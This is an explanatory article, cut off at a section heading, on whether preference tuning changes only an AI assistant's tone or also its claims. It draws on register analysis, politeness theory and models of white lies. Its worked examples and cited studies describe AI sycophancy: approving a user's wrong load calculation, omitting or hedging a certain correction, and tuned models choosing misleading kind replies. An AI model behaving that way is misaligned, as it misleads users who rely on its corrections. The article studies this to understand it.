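# Does preference tuning change only how a language model speaks, or also what it says? Evidence from register and politeness analysis

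## What preference tuning does, and what register and content mean

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, a model learns from judgements about which of several answers to the same request is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT in 2022. Users can easily see the effect on style, as assistants write warmly, in orderly sections and often at length. It is harder to tell whether preference tuning also changes which claims assistants make, how firmly they commit to those claims and whether the claims match the model's beliefs. The same words convey both tone and content, so a change in tone can hide a change in content or be mistaken for one.

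Preference tuning had an early reputation for being "just style transfer". In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) agrees that it works largely on style but objects to the word "just", arguing that style is "intertwined with what the information is". Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by style and information, and linguistics has more precise terms for both.

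### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

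Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes first. It continues next-token prediction on example requests paired with good answers, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. In preference tuning, people or other models then compare whole answers, and training makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program instead of a rater judges the answer by checking a mathematical result or running code.

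The amount of data used has grown quickly. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning and about 33,000 prompts for collecting comparisons. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a million preference pairs. The leading commercial models of 2026 go through many rounds of such training, and their makers do not publish the details.

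### One number per answer

To learn from comparisons, a training method has to turn choices into a signal. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices: a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for each answer. They then train the assistant, π, to maximise

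average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which this stage starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known exact solution:

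π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this formula so that the reward becomes β × log(π / π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so DPO can train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the same objective, though real training only approximates its solution.

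Suppose a user asks whether a piece of working is right, and the reference model answers "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30%. Suppose also that raters prefer to be told "yes", so that answer earns one more point of reward, and that β is 0.5. The formula then multiplies the odds of "yes" by e², or about 7.4, and the tuned model answers "yes" 76% of the time. Tuning can therefore reverse a model's usual answer just by reweighting the answers it already gave, even if, as the "superficial alignment hypothesis" proposes, such training mainly selects a format for knowledge the base model already has.

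The reward is a single number for the whole answer. The data look the same whether a rater picked an answer for its friendliness or its accuracy, and a one-point gain in reward raises the answer's probability by the same amount in either case. The penalty applies to any departure from the reference model's habits, whether it turns a paragraph into a bulleted list or a "no" into a "yes". The reward also contains no absolute standard. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the solution unchanged. If both answers in a pair are false, training still pushes the model towards the one the rater preferred. Nothing in the objective separates style from content, so any separation has to come from the raters' choices and from how the model generalises from them.

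### Register, genre and style

Register is the variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, surveys the main accounts of it. In the tradition of the linguist Michael Halliday, three aspects of the situation shape the language. Field is the activity and its subject, tenor is the relationship between speaker and audience, and mode is the channel and the organisation of the text. When someone asks an assistant to check a load calculation, the field is engineering, the tenor is that between an adviser and a stranger who wants help, and the mode is typed exchange. Raters' tastes are likely to affect tenor first, since it concerns how an answer treats the reader.

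Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, associate register with features that are frequent throughout a text because they suit its purpose. Conversation is full of questions and of "I" and "you" because two people are addressing each other. Genre concerns the conventions that structure a complete text, such as the way a letter opens, and a genre feature may occur only once. Style concerns features that reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than the text's purpose. In an assistant's answer, a high rate of "you" is a matter of register, a closing offer of further help belongs to genre, and a fondness for one particular adjective would be style. Register and style can overlap. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) cites work which found that individual authors "write in subtly different registers".

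Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan counted the meanings typical of a situation as part of its register, so their definition includes some content. Biber and Conrad's countable features suit this question better. News reports and conversations both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and it takes a sample of texts to establish that difference. Content differs in kind, because adding a single "not" can reverse a claim.

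### What changed: form, claims, commitment, honesty

Lambert prints two explanations of RLHF, one from Tülu 3 70B after instruction tuning and one after DPO, and remarks that they hold "similar information". The second is longer and uses numbered lists and bold headings. It also makes claims that the first does not, such as that inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour) is a technique used in RLHF. One pair of answers proves little about preference tuning, but it shows that answers described as "similar" can still make different claims, which is why the question of what changed needs to be split into four.

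Form includes register, genre, style and layout. Content consists of an answer's claims and the commitment attached to each. A claim is a proposition that the answer presents as true, and commitment is how firmly the answer asserts it. Honesty is agreement between what a model claims and what tests suggest it believes.

*SWAY* (2026) places commitment on a scale from possibility through probability to certainty. Hedges such as "perhaps" move a claim down that scale, and boosters such as "certainly" move it up. Researchers often measure commitment by counting these words, though context can change what they signal. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) discards a marker if a negation comes just before it, as in "not clearly". *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treats its count of words like "may" and "could" as an upper bound on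 hedging, because "may" can also grant permission and "could" can describe an ability. According to politeness theory, a speaker may also hedge without being any less certain, only to protect the listener's face, which is the self-image a person wants others to respect.

An example shows how the four questions differ. A user wants to hang a 500 kg water tank from a bracket with a limit of 2,000 newtons (N). The user has written the load as 500 N, concludes that the bracket can easily hold the tank, and asks whether the calculation is right. It is wrong because kilograms measure mass, and on Earth a mass of 500 kg weighs about 4,900 N, more than twice the limit.

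| Reply | Wording | Difference from the plain correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | "No. 500 kg weighs about 4,900 N, not 500 N, so the tank is too heavy for the bracket." | None |
| Polite correction | "Thanks for showing your working! One thing to fix before you drill: 500 kg weighs about 4,900 N, not 500 N, so the tank is too heavy for the bracket." | Form |
| Hedged correction | "Thanks for showing your working! It might be worth another look at the units: 500 kg could perhaps weigh about 4,900 N, not 500 N, so the tank may be too heavy for the bracket." | Form and commitment |
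| Omission | "Thanks for showing your working! Comparing the load with the bracket's limit is the right method. Do check the wall fixings too." | Form and claims: the error has gone unmentioned |
| Approval | "Thanks for showing your working! Yes, that's right: the load is 500 N, so the bracket will hold it easily." | Form, claims and honesty, if the model has detected the error |

Counting only exclamation marks, thanks and second-person pronouns would make the polite correction look similar to the approval, even though only the approval would lead the user to put the tank on the wall. Hedging the correction is a fault here because the unit conversion is certain. On a question where the evidence is mixed, the same "could perhaps" might be better calibrated, so a less committed answer is not necessarily less accurate.

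Whether the approval is dishonest depends on what the model believes, which the wording cannot reveal. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. If the assistant gives 4,900 N whenever someone neutrally asks for the weight of 500 kg, the approval contradicts its belief. If it really mistakes kilograms for newtons, the approval is inaccurate but honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction using a football referee who distrusts the linesman without reason and so has a false picture of the game. His calls can match what he believes and still be wrong. Ren and colleagues count only false statements as lies. They exclude omissions and record non-committal answers separately as evasion, so a model could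 score well on honesty and still let the tank go up.

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or candour, cuts across the table's categories, and researchers define it differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition, a tendency to match users' beliefs over the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement more strictly: the model repeats a user's false claim although it can demonstrably give the right answer. Of the table's examples, only the approval fits this definition. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less grounded in evidence or less likely to correct the user. Leaving out a correction or hedging in place of one can meet these conditions, but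 a friendly tone alone does not, so this definition also covers the table's omission and probably its hedged correction.

Some measures make the opposite error and penalise polite corrections. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the top comment said they had. A language model rewrote each comment to sound more receptive while keeping its verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet existing measures of "social sycophancy" rated the rewrites as markedly more sycophantic. This is good evidence that the measures respond to manner, but weaker evidence that only manner changed, because receptive language includes hedging. A rewrite can keep the verdict "you were in the wrong" but state it less firmly, and a check on the verdict alone would not catch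 that.

### The stages that most comparisons merge

Most published comparisons set a base model against a finished assistant. Instruction tuning, preference tuning and often RLVR happen between the two, so these comparisons don't show which stage produced a difference. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most releases, including Llama 3, come without checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the stages in between. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies how these stages change models' use of what they internally represent, could follow the change stage by stage only in the OLMo and Apertus families, whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage.

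Where checkpoints from each training stage exist, preference tuning is not always the main cause of the difference between a base model and an assistant. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured how widely models' continuations spread when they write stories. In one open pipeline, instruction tuning narrowed the spread most. DPO then lowered the measure from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, lowered it from 2.35 to 2.19. The pattern varied with the training recipe and model size, so one cannot assign a standard share of the difference to preference tuning.

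Base models are an awkward baseline. They seldom answer a bare question reliably, so researchers put sample answers in the prompt, and those samples bring their own register. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addressed this by prompting its base models with three examples, keeping lists and emphasis in one condition and removing them in the other. Base models may also have already seen assistant-like text in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports deliberately mixing instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training. Comparing the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model avoids most of these problems, and OLMo and Tülu 3 are among the few model families that allow this comparison.

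## Reasons from theory to expect style and content to move together

The training objective does not distinguish tone from content, so how far the two separate in practice depends partly on language itself. If speakers could always change their style without changing the message, raters could reward a friendly tone without affecting what answers claim. Linguists have argued since the 1970s about how often speakers can do this, and research on politeness suggests that people often give up some information to be tactful.

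### Different ways of saying the same thing

In the 1960s the American linguist William Labov began to study systematically how speakers choose between competing forms such as "singing" and "singin'". The central idea is the linguistic variable, which *Variation in Linguistic Systems* (Walker, 2010) provisionally defines as "different ways of saying the same thing". Both pronunciations refer to the same activity, but how often people use each depends on their social background and the situation.

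To measure a variable, researchers have to count both the places where a speaker used a form and the places where the speaker could have used it but did not, a rule known as the principle of accountability. In Walker's example, a conversation contains 50 words that end in an unstressed "-ing" and the speaker drops the "g" in 20 of them, so the rate is 40%. The same rule applies to hedges in an assistant's answers, where each claim is an opportunity to hedge. A count of "perhaps" per thousand words cannot show whether a model hedges the same claims more often or makes more claims that deserve a hedge.

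Labov's instructions for defining a variable, in *Sociolinguistic Patterns* (1972), concern phonetic variants, and few people would argue that dropping a "g" changes what a sentence means. Researchers soon extended the method to grammar, where it is less obvious that variants share a meaning. Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, objected to the extension. Her best-known example is Spanish conditional clauses with "si" ("if"), in which speakers alternate between several verb forms. She argued that these forms differ in meaning. In a rough English parallel, "If I have time, I'll come" and "If I had time, I'd come" concern the same visit and the same condition, but the second implies that the speaker probably won't come, so the two differ in commitment and therefore in content.

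Lavandera's objection fits an older and broader principle, held by the linguist Dwight Bolinger, that language naturally preserves "one form for one meaning and one meaning for one form". Chalcraft (2005), in *Syntactic variation and synonymy*, found versions of this principle in various theories of grammar, and found that its opponents disagree among themselves about what kind of sameness should count.

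Labov replied to Lavandera in the same year by narrowing what "the same thing" means. He counted two sentences as equivalent if they describe the same state of affairs, so that one is true whenever the other is, even if they differ in emphasis or attitude. In *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, Romaine (1981) replied to both that the extension to grammar was premature, because no existing theory of meaning was precise enough to determine when two constructions were equivalent.

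In *Social Interest, Linguistic Indifference*, David Sankoff (1994) accepts that almost any two constructions differ in meaning in some contexts, but denies that the difference is active every time somebody uses one of them. In ordinary talk, he argues, speakers often don't intend the distinction and listeners don't notice it, so it is neutralised. Researchers must therefore read each example in context and judge what the speaker meant. Sankoff concedes that no objective test can show whether a speaker chose a form for its nuance or would have been equally happy with the other. He also warns that speakers may be wrong about their own reasons when they look back on a choice.

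Almost forty years after Lavandera's article, Labov still described her objection as a challenge to all studies of variation above the level of pronunciation in *Some parallels, accidental and expected* (2017). He also cited an opposing warning from Shana Poplack and Nathalie Dion, who studied how French speakers refer to the future. They observed that the search for a separate meaning behind every form had led linguists and grammarians to propose distinctions that usage does not support.

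On Labov's narrow definition, we can in principle separate register from content in a model's answers. If two answers describe the same state of affairs, any other difference between them is style. But "The tank is too heavy" and "I think the tank is too heavy" describe the same tank, so this method could misclassify a real difference in commitment as style. If Lavandera is right, a model that starts using more conditionals has probably changed what it says, at least slightly. Sankoff's view implies that a hedge may express doubt in one answer but be only a habit in another. This view fits the evidence on hedges best, though it means that counting words can't settle whether content has changed.

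Assistants also mostly write, so their style rarely involves pronunciation, the one level of language where it is uncontroversial that variants share a meaning. The closest written equivalents to saying "singin'" for "singing" are contractions, spelling and some layout choices. Replacing "do not" with "don't" rarely changes a claim. But the other features that make an answer sound friendly or authoritative, such as questions, modal verbs, intensifiers and hedges, have meanings of their own.

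Those meanings can even produce the social effect. In *Social Meaning and Linguistic Variation*, Hall-Lew, Moore and Podesva (2021) describe a study of the Italian intensifier "-issimo" by Andrea Beltrama and Laura Staum Casasanto. Listeners judged speakers who attached it to nouns, as in "gelatissimo", to be much more outgoing, excitable and friendly. Beltrama and Staum Casasanto attribute this impression to the suffix's ordinary intensifying meaning. If the same holds for English boosters, raters who reward friendliness will also reward words that strengthen claims.

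### Politeness and the cost of a correction

The most influential theory of politeness gives a reason to expect warmth and agreement to go together. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set it out in 1978 and republished it as a book, *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*, in 1987. They took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided it into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to be left free to act. A request threatens the listener's negative face, while criticism and disagreement threaten positive face. Even a useful correction, such as pointing out an arithmetic error, is therefore a face-threatening act.

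Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers estimate the weight of the threat by adding three quantities:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act. In an invented example that scores each factor from 1 to 5, pointing out an arithmetic mistake has an R of 2. Telling a close colleague of equal rank gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and telling a senior manager the speaker has barely met gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The mistake is the same in both cases, but the theory predicts a more cautious strategy with the manager.

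The strategies are ordered by the threat they suit, from lightest to heaviest. The table applies them to the user who thinks a 500 kg water tank weighs 500 N.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | States the point with no softening | "500 kg weighs 4,900 N. Don't hang it." |
| Positive politeness | States it and shows liking or common ground | "Nice clear working. We just need to fix the units: 500 kg weighs 4,900 N." |
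| Negative politeness | States it while avoiding pressure | "Sorry to be fussy, but might 500 kg be closer to 4,900 N?" |
| Off record | Hints and leaves the listener to work it out | "Kilograms and newtons are easy to mix up." |
| Withholding the act | Does not raise the point | "Do check the wall fixings." |

Near the top of the scale, speakers change their manner but keep the claim. Further down, they weaken their commitment to the claim, then only hint at it, and finally drop it. Manner and content overlap even near the top, since Brown and Levinson list white lies and hedged opinions among the techniques of positive politeness, as ways to avoid open disagreement. The theory therefore predicts that as speakers become more anxious to protect face, they will at some point start to change what they say.

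Politeness theory describes people, but it is relevant to an assistant whether or not the assistant has a face to protect. People who did have one wrote its training text and made many of the judgements that shape it. If people usually express agreement warmly and disagreement coolly or indirectly, a base model will learn that pattern along with the rest of the language.

Critics of Brown and Levinson have mainly attacked the word "universals" in their book's title. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers attend less to an individual's freedom from imposition than to each person's place in the group. In Japanese, even a remark about what day it is requires a verb form that marks the relationship between speaker and listener, although the remark threatens nobody. Sachiko Ide added in 1989 that much Japanese politeness follows social convention rather than a speaker's strategic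 choice. Yueguo Gu argued in 1990 that in Chinese an insistent dinner invitation, which Brown and Levinson would count as a threat to negative face, is normally polite. These criticisms undermine the claim that one scale of strategies fits every culture, but not the narrower point that disagreement often carries a social risk. They also mean that the trade-off between tact and information may differ from one group of raters to another.

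### Tact or doubt

A hedge such as "you may be mistaken" can express either doubt or tact. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested how listeners choose between these readings. Earlier research had found a "severity bias": people who hear that a medical condition is "possible" judge it more probable if it is more serious. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected that listeners interpreted "possible" as tact when the news was bad.

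In the study, 810 adults in France imagined that their family doctor had told them, "you will possibly suffer from insomnia soon", and, separately, the same about deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. For each one, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers averaged the best-matching values. Participants then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful.

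| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Among those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |

The severity bias almost disappears among people who interpreted the doctor the same way. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the average estimates were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. The overall difference arises because far more people took the word as tact when it introduced deafness. But participants reported their interpretation after giving their estimates, so someone who had already settled on a high probability may have called the doctor tactful to make sense of it.

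Studies of speakers matter as well as studies of listeners, because a tuned model is in the speaker's position. *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* describes three experiments in which participants conveyed a probability by choosing a phrase from a list. Those trying to be polite consistently communicated a different level of risk from those trying to be informative. Studies of speakers are scarcer, and *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that nearly all the earlier research had looked only at listeners.

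Words for quantity can behave in the same way. In an example from Terkourafi, a linguist at Leiden University, "Some people loved your poem" suggests that others did not, but "Some people hated your poem" doesn't rule out that everyone did, because a kind speaker might say "some" even then.

The tactful use is common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study of American English in which speakers used 39% of probability terms to manage face rather than to convey likelihood. A researcher who counted every "might" and "possibly" in that material as uncertainty would have misread about two in five of them. Users can misread these words too. If a tuned model adds "possibly" to a correction, one reader may conclude that the model is fairly sure and another that the matter is open. Even if the word was added purely for style, the second reader gets less information than a plain correction would have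 given.

### A model of the polite speaker

*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical model of the trade-off between truth and kindness. The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by considering why a speaker would choose them. In the paper's scenario, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann what she thought. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts and chooses one of eight replies: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" or the negation of one of these.

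Each reply w has a total utility, made up of three goals and a cost:

U(w) = ω_inf × ln P(s | w) + ω_soc × E[V | w] + ω_pres × ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The first term rewards informativeness. P(s | w) is the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's true rating s after hearing w, so the term is highest when he can work out what she really thinks. The second term, kindness, is the number of hearts Bob expects after hearing w. The third is self-presentation. Bob also considers how informative and how kind Ann was trying to be, and φ is the mixture she wants him to see, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. C(w) slightly penalizes longer replies. The weights ω set the importance of each of the three goals.

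Ann then chooses each reply with a probability proportional to exp(α × U(w)), where a higher α makes her choose the best reply more reliably. The formula for an ideally tuned model uses the same exponential weighting, with 1/β in place of α, but it also includes a reference model that keeps the tuned model close to its earlier behavior.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. Suppose the poem deserves one heart, Ann considers only three replies, α is 3, and we ignore the cost and the third goal for now. The middle columns of the table give Bob's beliefs after each reply, and the last three columns give the chance that Ann chooses that reply.

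| Reply | Bob's probability for one heart | Hearts Bob expects | Information 0.7, kindness 0.3 | Information 0.5, kindness 0.5 | Information 0.2, kindness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 60% | 0.60 | 67% | 35% | 3% |
| "It wasn't bad" | 25% | 1.85 | 33% | 62% | 36% |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | 2.87 | 0.1% | 2% | 61% |

With equal weights, "It was bad" scores 0.5 × ln 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.04. "It wasn't bad" scores 0.23 and "It was amazing" scores −0.87, so the indirect reply scores highest. As the weight on kindness increases, Ann moves from a blunt truth to a vague remark and then to a lie, though her opinion of the poem stays the same.

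Suppose Ann also has the third goal, to seem both honest and kind, and Bob would see her that way with probability 0.6 if she says the vague "It wasn't bad" but only 0.2 if she gives either of the other replies. If all three goals have equal weight, the chance that she says "It wasn't bad" rises from 62% to 79%.

Yoon and colleagues tested the full model on 202 people in the United States. Each participant read twelve scenarios that combined the four ratings with three instructions: be informative, be kind, or be both. The instructions did not mention self-presentation. When the work was bad and they were told to be both informative and kind, participants turned to negations such as "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices. A version without kindness explained 96%, but a comparison that penalises needless flexibility favoured the full model by a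 factor of more than 50,000.

The fitted weights moved in the expected direction. The instruction to be kind gave weights of 0.31 on kindness and 0.25 on information, and the instruction to be informative gave 0.02 and 0.36. Self-presentation had the largest weight in all three conditions, between 0.44 and 0.62. Yoon and colleagues report that earlier versions of the model, which used only the factors in Brown and Levinson's theory, could not account for the data, a failure they discovered only by writing the factors as equations.

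The model assumes that Ann can be kind only by making Bob think his poem is better. She cannot thank him for sharing it, or praise one line and then give an honest verdict, so being kinder about a bad poem always means being less informative. Real speakers have more options, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge with the example of complimenting a metaphor in the second stanza. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) makes the same criticism of this family of models, which mostly explain choices among a few fixed utterances rather than the range of strategies people use when they write freely. The model therefore shows how tone and content move together when a speaker has no independent way to be nice, but not how often speakers are in that position.

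### Fitting the model to language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave similar scenes to language models. Each prompt described a cake, a poem or another creation, stated the speaker's true opinion on a scale from one to five stars, and asked the language model to pick one of the eight replies. The researchers then used the polite-speech model to infer which values of φ, α and the three weights would best explain the pattern of choices.

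They first examined commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in late 2024 and early 2025. Instructions changed the models' inferred weights in sensible directions, and by more than they had changed people's weights. A model told to give accurate feedback showed a high weight on information. A model told to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback" showed a lower weight on information, a higher weight on self-presentation and a sharp drop in φ, meaning its choices projected kindness over honesty.

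Murthy and colleagues had predicted that a sycophantic model would put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on giving information or actually pleasing the listener. The models from all three companies fit this prediction when the prompt told them to put flattery ahead of feedback. This is suggestive, but the models had been instructed to flatter, and the study had no separate measure of sycophancy to check the pattern against. The researchers propose repeating the analysis on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

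The training experiments are more directly relevant to preference tuning. Murthy and colleagues tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, DPO and PPO, giving eight combinations. One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains AI models' judgements, which favour following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Every run began with supervised training on the preferred answers. The researchers then tested checkpoints at regular intervals through the preference stage, so the shifts they traced occurred during that stage.

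Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training. In both models, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information than HH-RLHF did, while HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness, more visibly with DPO than with PPO. These differences match what each dataset was meant to encourage. The starting model mattered at least as much. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with every dataset and method tested, and the preference data changed both models without making them converge.

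Because kindness in this model always works through what the listener comes to believe, a higher weight on it means a change in content. In a scene about a two-star cake, a model with that profile more often picks a reply that would mislead the baker. The experiment is therefore evidence that the choice of preference data can affect how truthfully a model answers, and that this can happen early in training. Several limits keep the evidence narrow:

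- The starting models had already been through their developers' own instruction tuning and later training, so the results describe additional preference tuning and not the step from a base model to an assistant.
- The models chose from a list. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the method to free text, but smaller models could not produce a set of replies that covered the full range of opinions.
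- One version of the question asked what another person would be "most likely to say". A model could answer that well by predicting human white lies, without being inclined to tell any.
- The weights summarise choices. They do not show that anything inside the model computes a trade-off between truth and kindness.

### What happens when raters reward only warmth

Politeness theory gives a reason to expect warm answers to agree with users more often than cool ones do. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how such a link would affect the results of preference tuning.

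Suppose a user makes a false claim and asks whether it is right. The reference model's answers fall into four groups: warm and agreeing (probability 0.15), warm and correcting (0.15), cool and agreeing (0.10), and cool and correcting (0.60). It agrees with the user 25% of the time. Suppose also that the raters care only about tone. A warm answer earns one point of reward whether it agrees or corrects, a cool answer earns nothing, and β is 0.5, as in the earlier example of the user's working. Tuning multiplies the probability of every warm answer by about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one.

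| Answer | Linked: before | Linked: after | Independent: before | Independent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and agreeing | 15% | 38% | 7.5% | 19% |
| Warm and correcting | 15% | 38% | 22.5% | 57% |
| Cool and agreeing | 10% | 3.4% | 17.5% | 6% |
| Cool and correcting | 60% | 20.6% | 52.5% | 18% |
| **All agreeing answers** | **25%** | **41.4%** | **25%** | **25%** |

In the linked case, agreement with the false claim rises from 25% to about 41%, although nobody rewarded agreement. Half of the warm answers agree with the claim both before and after tuning, but tuning raises the share of answers that are warm from 30% to 76%.

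The right-hand columns start from the same 30% of warm answers and the same 25% of agreeing ones, but make tone and agreement independent, so that a warm answer is no more likely to agree than a cool one. Here the reward makes the model just as warm and leaves agreement exactly where it was. A simple formula covers both cases:

change in agreement = rise in warmth × (agreement among warm answers − agreement among cool answers)

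In the linked model, agreement rises by 0.46 × (0.50 − 0.143), or about 0.16. In the independent model, the difference in brackets is zero, so agreement does not change. If warm answers in the reference model had been more likely to correct the user, rewarding warmth would have reduced agreement. However strongly raters favour warmth alone, agreement in the linked model cannot rise above 50%, the rate among warm answers at the start.

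Real training can depart from this. Raters may like agreement for its own sake, which would push the figure higher. A network also stores tone and content in the same parameters, so training on one could affect the other even if the reference model's answers showed no link between them. Experiments that train models to be warmer can test whether agreement also rises.

The link does not make the side effect inevitable, because raters can also judge content. In the linked example, subtracting 0.38 points from answers that agree with the false claim brings agreement back to 25%, and 72% of the answers are still warm.

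## Corpus comparisons of grammar and register in base and tuned models

Corpus linguists, who count features in large collections of text, can measure how much tuning changes a model's tone, which matters if a change of tone can also change content. In the usual design, a base model and a tuned model each continue the same human-written passage, and researchers compare the grammar of the continuations with what the human author wrote next. Most of these studies find that tuned models depart further from human writing than base models do, though a 2026 paper disputes that tuning is the cause.

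### How multidimensional analysis works

The main tool is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber set out in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. Single features are hard to interpret, since a text with few past-tense verbs might be a contract, a recipe or a weather forecast. Biber looked instead for groups of features that rise and fall together, on the assumption that they do so because they serve a common purpose. The method has five steps:

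1. Software tags each word with its grammatical category and counts 67 features, from contractions and past-tense verbs to passives and several kinds of relative clause.
2. It turns each count into a rate, such as the number per hundred words, so that long and short texts are comparable.
3. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds sets of features whose rates go together across many texts. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many uses of "you" and few nouns.
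4. The researcher considers what the texts at each end of a set have in common and names the dimension accordingly. This step is a matter of judgement.
5. The software adds up the relevant rates to give each text a score on every dimension.

Biber found six dimensions in English:

| Dimension | One end | Other end | Features typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | "You", contractions, present-tense verbs |
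| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past-tense verbs, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with "who" and "which" |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | "Will", "must", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Tightly integrated | "That" clauses after verbs such as "think" |

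This example shows how to score a 500-word text, using invented numbers and only three of the more than twenty features in Dimension 1. The last column shows how many standard deviations the text is above or below the average of a reference corpus.

| Feature | Rate per 100 words | Reference average | Standard deviation | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
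| "Not" | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1.0 |
| Nouns | 15 | 18 | 3 | −1.0 |

Nouns belong to the informational end, so the software subtracts their value. The score is 2.0 + 1.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, which makes the text more involved than average.

Researchers can run a new multidimensional analysis on their own texts, or they can place those texts on Biber's existing dimensions with a program such as Andrea Nini's Multidimensional Analysis Tagger. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) took the first approach with 20 frequent features and found three dimensions instead of Biber's six. Fixed dimensions make studies easier to compare, but Biber derived them from twentieth-century human texts, so they may miss habits specific to language models.

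Hedges and boosters are both common in conversation, so both count towards the involved end of Dimension 1. This is a drawback for studying commitment, because dropping hedges would move a model in the same direction as dropping boosters, although the first change would make it sound surer of its claims and the second less sure.

### A denser, noun-heavy style

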